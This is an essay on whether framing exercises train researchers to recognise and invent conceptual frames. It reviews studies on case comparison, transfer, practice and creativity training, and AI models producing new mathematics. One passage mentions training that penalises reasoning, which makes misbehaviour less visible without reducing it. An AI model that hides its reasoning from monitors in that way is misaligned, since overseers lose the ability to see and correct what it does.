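People who compared two cases did markedly better than people who studied the same two separately, and the more help they got with the comparison, the more often they used the strategy in a face-to-face negotiation. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (2003), in *Analogical Learning in Negotiation Teams*, found the same for teams. Teams that analysed the cases separately did no better than teams with no training. Working in a team neither helped nor hurt much compared with negotiating alone, so doing framing exercises in pairs may not make up for skipping the comparison.

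*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 336 tests from 57 experiments on comparison. Effects are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.50 means that the average person who compared cases did better than about 69 percent of those who learned another way.

| Tests included | Average effect |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Control group studied the same cases one at a time | 0.37 |
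| Test followed immediately | 0.57 |
| Test came on a later day | 0.22 |
| Learners looked only for similarities | 0.68 |
| Learners looked for similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| Learners got the principle before comparing | 0.37 |
| Learners got the principle after comparing | 1.18 |

The second figure is the most relevant to framing exercises, because a solver who lists cases one at a time is already studying cases. The effect on a later day is even smaller, and would put the average learner ahead of only 59 percent of the others. Learners' previous experience made no reliable difference, which is encouraging for researchers who already know a concept well.

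The figures are averages over published work of uneven quality. Alfieri and colleagues calculated that it would take 2,795 unpublished experiments without an effect to make the overall result statistically insignificant. This rules out comparison having no effect, but the true effect could still be smaller than the average. The six experiments from conference proceedings averaged 0.28, compared with 0.59 for those in leading journals.

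The large effect of giving the principle afterwards is also somewhat uncertain. It rests on 29 tests, and in all of them learners looked only for similarities, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the timing. Three of the experiments were by the same two researchers. The idea is still plausible, because a student who has struggled to say what two cases share has a use for the principle afterwards.

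### Rewriting an exercise as a comparison

The *Framing Practicum* exercise on stable equilibrium first explains the marble and the bowl, then has readers come up with cases one at a time. A version based on these experiments would start with two cases and wait to name the frame.

| Question | A runner's temperature | A supermarket queue |
|---|---|---|
| What goes back to its usual value? | Body temperature | The number of people waiting |
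| What disturbs it for a while? | A sprint | A coach party |
| What brings it back? | Sweating | Staff open another till |
| What would change the usual value? | A fever | The manager employs fewer cashiers |

The solver fills in the table, then writes one sentence that is true of both cases and mentions neither bodies nor shops. They then read the definition and compare it with their sentence. If they wrote "two things that get busy and then calm down", they have noticed the same kind of similarity as the hero who saves the day. The last row should help them see that something has to push the system back.

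After that, they can look for new cases as before, but they should put each one in a new column and answer the same questions. This takes perhaps ten minutes more than listing three cases. It also exposes weak examples, since the third row would be blank for the planet that stays "in orbit" after a push.

Near misses, such as a marble on a flat table, can come at the end. In the experiments, looking for similarities worked better than looking for both similarities and differences. But this comparison is between different studies, and hardly any of them tested looking for differences alone, so it is no reason to leave near misses out.

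### Comparing problems nobody has solved

All this assumes that people will study the right cases before they need them. Two psychologists tested whether comparison could also help people who had read only one story, without comparing it with another. They reused the story of the general and added a second problem, about an oil-well fire that needs a huge amount of foam when no hose is large enough. Of the students who read the story and then tried only the tumour problem, 15 percent solved it. Of those who read the story and then compared the tumour and fire problems, both still unsolved, 54 percent did.

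When students were given both problems but not asked to compare them, 15 percent again found the solution. But the students who were asked to compare the problems were also told that one strategy would solve both, which is a kind of hint. In a follow-up, 51 percent of students who had read the story about the general and compared the problems found the solution, as did 34 percent of those who compared the problems without reading the story. So comparing the problems helped students both remember the story and work out the answer without it.

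A researcher usually doesn't know which other problem has the same solution. Minervino, Olguín and Trench (2017), in *Promoting Interdomain Analogical Transfer*, found an exercise that doesn't require knowing this. They first confirmed that comparing two analogous problems helped, while comparing the tumour problem with an unrelated one didn't. Then they had other people make up their own analogous problem before solving the tumour problem, and this group also did better than people who worked on the tumour problem alone.

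Someone studying Google's penalty on written reasoning could invent a school that punishes pupils who admit to copying. The teachers would hear fewer confessions but couldn't tell whether pupils were copying less. Describing what the school and the training run have in common may remind the researcher of a case they already know, such as the aviation reporting system, that neither problem would have brought to mind alone.

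Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that management consultants who compared two negotiation cases were better at recalling a similar case from their own experience than consultants who analysed the two separately. It may therefore be worth spending a few minutes comparing two cases that somebody else has supplied before starting Wentworth's Existing Evidence exercise.

### How physicists sort problems

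Experts in established fields can recognise a frame quickly. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates to group 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as ramps or springs, while the doctoral students grouped them by the principle needed to solve them.

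For example, in one physics problem, a block slides down a frictionless ramp from a height of 5 metres. In another, a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, compressed by 10 centimetres, launches a 20-gram ball. The problems look different, but in both, stored energy turns into motion and the object reaches 10 metres per second.

Experts and beginners differ less sharply than this suggests. Mason and Singh, in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave a similar task to three introductory classes of more than a hundred students each. The better beginners overlapped heavily with the graduate students, some of whom sorted rather badly.

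Sorting is an easy way to test whether framing practice has worked. A group could write two dozen short problems from different fields, without naming any frames, and ask people to put together the ones they would approach in the same way. But neither study shows that practising sorting produces experts, since the doctoral students had also spent years solving such problems. Physics also has agreed principles to sort by, whereas someone writing the test for agent foundations has to decide which problems belong together, and their colleagues may disagree.

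### One frame or framing in general

"The skill transfers" can mean that someone who has practised using the idea of stable equilibrium will recognise one in an unfamiliar setting. It can also mean that practising eleven frames makes a person better at noticing a twelfth, or at research in general. The experiments on the general and the tumour support only the first, narrower claim, because the final problem always had the same solution as the training cases.

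Psychologists don't agree on how far such transfer reaches. Alfieri and colleagues count transfer from an army to a tumour as near because the solution carries over without modification, though most people would call it far because the two look so unlike. The average effect was 0.34 instead of 0.52 when learners had to adapt what they had learned.

The broader claim has found little support in other fields. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, reviewed research on whether chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory training improve other abilities, such as intelligence or school performance. The apparent benefits were small, and smaller still in better-designed studies, especially those that gave the control group another engaging activity instead of nothing. In 2023, Sala and Gobet reviewed newer evidence on cognitive training and concluded that its overall far-transfer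 effect was zero.

Someone who learns what a channel is can use the idea wherever there is one. Framing exercises therefore don't depend on the kind of transfer people hoped for from chess, where players learn openings and endgames that are no use in a mathematics test. Teaching general rules can work when the rules apply. Catrambone and Holyoak cite work by Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), who taught people statistical principles with examples and found that they used them on new everyday problems. A later study by Fong and Nisbett found that after two weeks people did better in the subject their examples had come from than in others, though they still did better than untrained people in both. This is a reason to take the examples for each frame from several fields.

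So anyone planning a set of exercises should assume, as Wentworth does in the 80 percent estimate, that each frame needs its own exercises. The choice of frames then matters more than it would if solvers were learning a general ability, since in that case any eleven frames would do.

### How much practice explains

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies of how performance varies with hours of deliberate practice. Practice accounted for 26 percent of the differences between people in games, 21 percent in music and 18 percent in sports, but only 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in professions. It also accounted for more in predictable activities, such as running, than in unpredictable ones, such as handling an emergency in an aeroplane.

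Ericsson and Harwell replied that many of these studies had counted activities that don't meet the conditions for deliberate practice, such as group lessons. When they kept only the studies they thought suitable, practice accounted for 29 percent of the variation in performance, or 61 percent after they corrected for errors in measuring both practice and performance. The correction more than doubles the figure, so much of the disagreement depends on how badly people remember how many hours they practised years ago.

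Neither side's figures measure how much a given person would gain from another hundred hours. They describe differences between people, and those who improve quickly may also choose to practise more. The figures also don't measure transfer, since the violinists practised the same skill they later performed. The low figure for professions is still discouraging for alignment theorists, whose work is at least as unpredictable as most. But it may reflect the practice available to professionals more than what good exercises could do. Ericsson and Harwell's objection applies most strongly to jobs in which nobody has worked out what to practise.

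### Creativity courses

Creativity training is closer to frame generation, and researchers have tested it much more often. *The Effectiveness of Creativity Training* (Scott, Leritz and Mumford, 2004) averaged 70 studies and found an effect of 0.68 standard deviations. The effect was 0.84 for solving set problems and 0.75 for divergent thinking (producing many ideas, such as uses for a brick), but only 0.35 for actual creative work. Courses spent listing uses for a brick give people practice at something very like the divergent-thinking test. The more successful courses taught specific thinking skills and used realistic exercises from the relevant field.

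More recent reviews disagree about how far to trust the published results. Haase, Hanel and Gronau (2023), in *Creativity Enhancement Methods for Adults*, combined 332 results on methods including courses, meditation and drugs. They found an average effect of 0.53 and no evidence of publication bias, the tendency for successful studies to be published more often than failures. Sio and Lortie-Forgues (2024), in *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, looked only at training but searched harder for failures, and 48 of their 169 studies were unpublished. They also found an average effect of 0.53, but with strong signs of publication bias, and adjusting for it lowered the estimate to about 0.3. They thought poor study designs had probably inflated even that.

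An effect of 0.3 would justify a few hours' work if it carried over to research. But counting new equilibria at the end of a framing course would have the same weakness as the brick test, because it would show only that people had become better at framing exercises.

### A trial that MATS could run

A training programme could test framing exercises while giving every trainee some practice. Half the trainees would practise the stable equilibrium frame, and the other half would spend the same amount of time on the information channel frame. A week later, in a session that appears to be about something else, everyone would get several research problems, some easier with one frame and some with the other. Nobody would mention frames until the trainees had written down an approach. Judges who didn't know which frame each trainee had practised would score the answers, and then the trainees would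 get a hint and try again. If the exercises train people to notice when a frame fits, each half should do better than the other on problems that suit its own frame before the hint, and the difference should mostly disappear afterwards.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If practice raised the share who noticed a frame from 16 to 47 percent, as comparison did in the laboratory, about 34 people in each half would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. For an effect size of 0.22, the average when people were tested on a later day, the same chance would require more than 300 in each half. A single group of trainees could therefore be enough to detect a large benefit, but several programmes would probably have to pool their results to detect a modest one.

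The trial could also include problems on a third frame that nobody had practised, and a third group that spent the time reading papers. If both groups that had practised framing beat the readers on those problems too, it would be the first good sign that people were learning something more general than the frames they had practised.

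## Can inventing a new frame be practised, or is it only recognised afterwards?

A trainee might learn to recognise every frame on a list and still never invent a new one. Ngo's promised post on constructing frames, part of the sequence *Meta-rationality*, was written in 2023 but published much later. By then Ngo had mostly stopped using the word "frame" but still broadly agreed with the ideas. The post presents the best case against a method for inventing frames, and also some reasons to think that practice could help.

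### A step with no method

Ngo thinks people learn almost all their frames from others, perhaps making small improvements. Scientists too usually solve puzzles within a frame they all accept, which Kuhn called normal science. When enough results don't fit the frame, there is a crisis, someone proposes a new frame, and normal science eventually resumes. Ngo finds it mysterious how people come up with new frames, and says they follow no consistent method. Kuhn likewise wrote that a new paradigm may come to a scientist all at once, even in the middle of the night, and that we may never be able to explain how.

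Ngo also objects to calling this a search, since an architect doesn't look through finished buildings until the right one turns up. A Bayesian can divide probability among listed hypotheses, but listing them already requires the concepts they are written in. Before Shannon, for example, nobody could have listed "this cable carries 50,000 bits per second", because the concept of a bit didn't exist. Ngo compares inventing a frame to solving a hard puzzle, and recognising a good one to checking the solution. Even recognition is difficult, since many scientists rejected evolution and relativity at first. New frames tend to have large gaps, so continuing with one can be more a leap of faith than a careful decision.

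Philosophers of science long neglected this step. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, or how someone comes to an idea, from the context of justification, or why others should accept it. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene as a ring after dozing off and seeing a snake bite its own tail, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained the number of different compounds they could make by replacing benzene's hydrogen atoms. The distinction is sensible. It shows that using a good method of discovery wouldn't make the result true, but such a method could still exist.

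### The frames that won

Kekulé told the story of his dream in 1890, 25 years after he published the benzene ring. Other chemists presumably had vivid dreams that led nowhere and didn't give speeches about them. Histories mostly record the frames that succeeded, so it is hard to learn a method from them.

Suppose a historian studies ten successful frames and finds that eight began as a metaphor from another field. Whether inventors should therefore borrow metaphors depends on how often failed frames began the same way. The historian hasn't counted the failures, and there could be 1,000 of them.

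| Failures that began as a metaphor | Success rate with a metaphor | Success rate without |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 2.0% | 0.3% |

Although the ten successes look the same in both cases, metaphors make no difference in the first and make success about six times as likely in the second.

Nancy Nersessian, who studies how physicists form concepts, partly avoids the problem by using notebooks, letters and drafts as well as published papers. A notebook entry from before the discovery can't have been tidied up to fit it, and it may include wrong turns that the physicist later forgot. But archives are much more likely to keep the notebooks of people like James Clerk Maxwell than those of people whose frames failed.

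### New frames from old ones

Ngo describes two ways people construct frames from ones they already have. In the first, someone finds that two seemingly conflicting frames are special cases of a more general one. In the second, which Ngo considers more important, someone reinterprets a frame's basic concepts, often by noticing an abstract similarity to something else.

Max Planck's work on the light given off by hot objects is a good example of the first. In 1900, Wilhelm Wien's formula worked well at high frequencies, but new measurements at low frequencies followed a different rule. Planck found a formula that agreed with both. If x is the frequency in suitable units, the average energy of each mode of vibration, as a multiple of the low-frequency value, is

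x/(eˣ − 1).

| x | Low-frequency rule | Wien | Planck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.00045 |

People could practise this kind of merging by writing down when each existing frame works, then looking for a new frame that reduces to each one in the cases where it works.

What happened next is harder to turn into an exercise. To derive the formula, Planck divided energy into small equal portions, and textbooks often say that he discovered the quantum by doing so. Kuhn argued in a later book that Planck did not intend this division as a physical claim in 1900, and that Einstein and others took that step from 1905 onwards. Historians still disagree. If Kuhn was right, people recognised the new frame only some years after Planck had written down its central equation.

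Kuhn also gave an example of the second way. Galileo found that a ball which rolls down one slope will roll up another to the same height, and he learned to see a pendulum the same way. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as many small pendulums joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum. Water leaves a hole 5 metres below the surface at about 10 metres per second, the speed it would gain by falling 5 metres. Each of them found something new by recognising an old case in an unfamiliar place, which is what the *Framing Practicum* tries to teach.

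Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace are an even better example, because they arrived at natural selection independently. Wallace thought of it during a fever, which seems to support the sceptics, but he was recalling Thomas Malthus's essay on population, which he had read more than ten years earlier. Darwin had also got the idea of a struggle for existence from Malthus. Thousands of other people, though, read Malthus and did not think of natural selection.

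Knowing many frames and recalling them easily probably helps, though we don't know how much. Eleven frames make 55 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. At ten minutes a pair, a theorist would need about nine hours to try every pair from eleven frames and about 200 hours for fifty, so knowing more frames makes it more important to notice which pairs are worth trying. Kuhn observed that people who invent new paradigms are usually very young or new to the field. This could mean that knowing a field's frames too well gets in the way, or that newcomers bring useful frames from elsewhere.

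### Eight steps to relative time

Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, argue that people can write down some of the rules by which physicists form concepts. They start from the philosopher C. S. Peirce's idea that scientists come up with explanations by constraining what would count as one. The constraint can be as simple as the kind of thing they are looking for. For example, someone who asks the time may get a wrong answer but won't be told "a burrito". Aguilar and Aguirre express such constraints as types, the labels programming languages use to distinguish numbers from text.

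A shorter 2026 version, also called *How are scientific concepts birthed?*, applies this to Einstein's discovery that time is relative. The physicist Hendrik Lorentz had introduced a "local time",

t′ = t − ux/c²,

where u is the Earth's speed, x the distance along its path and c the speed of light. Lorentz treated it as a mathematical trick. Starlight that falls straight down is a wave of the form f(ωt − ky). Replacing t with local time, and using k = ω/c, gives

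f(ωt − k(u/c)x − ky),

which is a wave tilted by an angle of u/c. The Earth moves at 30 kilometres per second, so the tilt is 1/10,000 of a radian, or about 20 arcseconds. Astronomers had known since the eighteenth century that stars appear to shift by this amount.

The tilted wave is now labelled both "artificial", because it came from a trick, and "empirical", because astronomers see it. The paper's next rule applies both labels to local time, which must therefore be at least partly real. Since local time depends on speed, time itself could be relative. The argument takes eight steps, and the paper calls it the assumption–conclusion switch because Einstein would have gone from Lorentz's conclusion back to a new view of Lorentz's assumption.

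The researchers chose these rules to fit a success they already knew about. They use a reconstruction by the historian John Norton, who says only that Einstein could have reasoned this way. The labels also cover the argument only as far as "partly real". The rules don't include the next step, to "time is relative", although the text does.

A different case shows what the rule is missing. To find the electric field near a large metal plate with a charge in front of it, physicists pretend that the plate is gone and that an opposite charge sits the same distance behind where it was. This gives exactly the right field in front of the plate. By the rule, the pretend charge should be partly real, but there is no charge there. The plate's actual charge is spread over its surface.

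The rule can still be useful as a prompt to look for something that everyone treats as a calculating device but that keeps giving the right answers. Planck's portions of energy were like that before Einstein took them literally, and so were quarks, which many physicists regarded as a mathematical convenience in the 1960s. These cases weren't used to write the rule, so they are slightly better evidence for it than relative time is. But they are famous successes, and nobody has counted the calculating devices that turned out not to describe anything real.

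The researchers also had a computer program look for the eight steps, and repeated this 150 times with each of three search methods. With some built-in constraints on which steps to try, a Bayesian search did best. Without them, both the Bayesian search and trying the possibilities one by one rarely succeeded. Only a Bayesian search guided by a neural network still worked reasonably well. Constraints help because they leave fewer sequences to search. With ten options at each step, there are 100 million sequences of eight steps, but with three options there are only 6,561.

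This partly answers Ngo's objection to "search", because the program builds its answer step by step instead of picking from a set of finished ones. But people who knew the answer had supplied the symbols, the labels and the permitted steps, so they had already set up the space to search, which Ngo argued is most of the work. A better test would be to fix the rules, give them to someone who doesn't know how a particular episode in physics ended, and count the wrong suggestions as well as the right ones.

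The paper ends by suggesting that such rules could help people learn to discover concepts themselves. That is worth trying, but nobody has tested it on learners yet.

### Where Ngo's argument applies

The philosopher Céline Henne, in *Framed and framing inquiry*, distinguishes two kinds of inquiry that are easy to confuse. A framed inquiry takes concepts for granted and uses them to answer a question, while a framing inquiry has to create, revise or expand the concepts themselves. Biochemists who study how temperature affects protein production are doing framed inquiry. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was doing framing inquiry when he worked out what "temperature" should mean. Henne also compares the two to legal cases. Most cases fall clearly under an existing law, but sometimes there is no precedent and a judge has to set one.

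Ngo's argument is about framing inquiry, so it hardly affects the *Framing Practicum*, where a solver who looks for stable equilibria already has the concept and only has to apply it. But Henne doesn't think the boundary is sharp, and expanding a set of concepts is much less mysterious than creating one from nothing.

Thomson's case mixes the two. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and air agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but differed slightly in between, with no obvious reason to trust one over another. Thomson wanted a scale that didn't depend on any substance. He noticed that he could base one on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, in which the efficiency of a perfect engine depends only on the two temperatures it works between. After a first attempt in 1848, he eventually defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat such an engine takes in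 to the heat it gives off. A perfect engine running between boiling water and melting ice gives off 273 joules for every 373 it takes in, so if the two temperatures are 100 degrees apart, they must be 373 and 273 degrees.

Thomson had to recognise that Carnot's theory applied, and practice might make that kind of recognition more likely. He also had to decide that the problem called for a new definition of temperature. Victor Regnault, in whose laboratory Thomson had worked, knew the same facts but looked for the most consistent thermometer instead. Regnault's approach was reasonable, and no exercise described so far would have told a student in 1848 whether to follow him or Thomson.

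### Invention on demand

AI models provide some evidence on whether invention has to wait for inspiration. *The QMA Singularity* (2025), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives a small example. Aaronson needed to track how close the largest of several numbers λᵢ came to 1. Within half an hour, GPT-5 suggested summing 1/(1 − λᵢ) over all of them. A λ of 0.9 adds 10 to this sum and a λ of 0.999 adds 1,000, so the sum gets large when any of the numbers is close to 1. Aaronson would have called a student clever for this idea, though it was obvious in hindsight. The model might have seen something similar in training, so we can't tell from the answer alone whether it recalled the idea or invented it.

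A year later, OpenAI released a much more impressive result, a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in which numbers return to zero after some limit, like the hours on a clock. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of a long list of such equations. The conjecture says that, when the limit is large enough, finding values that satisfy even 1 percent of them is NP-hard, which means a fast method for doing so would also solve a huge range of other problems that seem intractable. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her first impression was that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers had been using.

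About three weeks later, after studying the proof with colleagues, Moshkovitz described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is an old one that records, for every group of bits in a message, whether the number of ones is odd or even. A simple noise test changes the group slightly and checks that the answer stays the same. These two don't normally go together. If each bit has a 1 percent chance of being added to the group or dropped from it, a message with a single one passes 99 percent of the time, but a message with a hundred ones passes only

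(1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2 ≈ 57 percent,

even when the code contains no errors. So the short description makes the construction sound familiar but doesn't explain how to make it work. It took experts a few weeks to go from "bizarre" to a phrase made of known parts, and a historian who started from that phrase might easily underestimate how new the idea was.

According to Aaronson, OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 open problems, spending about three hours on each, and OpenAI had released 372 results. If the failures took as long as the successes, that is roughly 32 hours per result. Some of the results may not have needed a new idea, but at least one did, and the model produced it in an ordinary run. So invention doesn't always depend on chance inspiration, such as a dream.

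This is weaker evidence about framing a problem, because the model had to invent a construction but not the question. Subhash Khot had stated the conjecture in 2002, and mathematicians already knew what would count as a proof. On Epoch AI's own research tasks, where the goal was less exact, models tended to reuse existing ideas.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, January 2026) discusses a diagram in which Einstein drew an intuitive jump from experience to axioms, followed by ordinary deduction. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that a language model could probably do the deduction but was "structurally incapable" of the jump. Results since then don't settle this, because they are about mathematics and not new axioms for physics, but they do make it riskier to assume such a limit.

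Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which is to train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, presents this as a test for human-level AI, which Hassabis expects within two to three years. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, Michael Hla made an early attempt at a similar test. He trained a model on text from before 1900 and described the photoelectric effect to it, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon, but it mostly failed and seemed to be imitating the style of old physics. Another team's model, supposedly trained only on text up to 1930, sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly, so later knowledge must have leaked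 into its training data.

These failures are weak evidence of what stronger models could do. A sympathetic reader looking back would pick out the one good phrase among many bad ones, so the judges should score everything the model proposes.

Success would also need careful interpretation, because the model would start with much of the new frame. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity feels the same as acceleration, and Hermann Minkowski had joined space and time into a single geometry. Asking the model for a theory of gravity also tells it where to look, and Hla's model even received Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. Such prompts are like the hint in the fortress and tumour experiments. The hardest version of the test would give the model all of physics as of 1911 and ask which problem deserved a new frame.

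In 1912 Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for a way to describe curved spacetime, and Grossmann pointed him to the geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed decades earlier. Even in the standard example of invention, someone had to recognise where an existing theory applied.

### What a practicum could add

Wentworth designed the *Framing Practicum* to help people practise recognising known frames, and never claimed that it teaches them to invent new ones. But if Ngo is right that new frames are usually made from old ones, the exercises may indirectly help people invent frames by giving them more frames to build from.

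Theorists could also use an exercise to practise a small part of invention directly. As cream mixes into coffee, entropy, a measure of disorder that never falls in a closed system, rises until the two are fully mixed. But the cup looks simple at the start, complicated while the cream forms swirls, and simple again at the end. Aguilar and Aguirre mention that physicists have asked what quantity would rise and then fall in this way. Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette tried the size of a compressed computer file containing a blurred picture of the cup. Swirls take more space to describe than either separate layers or a uniform brown.

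The general task is to take a known concept, keep some of its properties, change one, and look for something that fits. Solvers can check their answer by seeing whether the quantity they propose falls at the end. Someone who proposes the number of cream droplets touching coffee, for example, will see that it keeps rising. But the exercise specifies which property to change, while a theorist working on a new problem also has to choose the property.

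It would be very hard to find out whether such practice leads to better frames in real research. Suppose a theorist writes down 50 candidate frames a year and one in 500 is good. Over ten years, the theorist has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one good frame. If practice doubled the success rate, that chance would rise to 86 percent. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, someone would have to follow about 50 theorists who practised and 50 who didn't for the whole ten years. They would also need a reliable way to recognise the good frames at the end.
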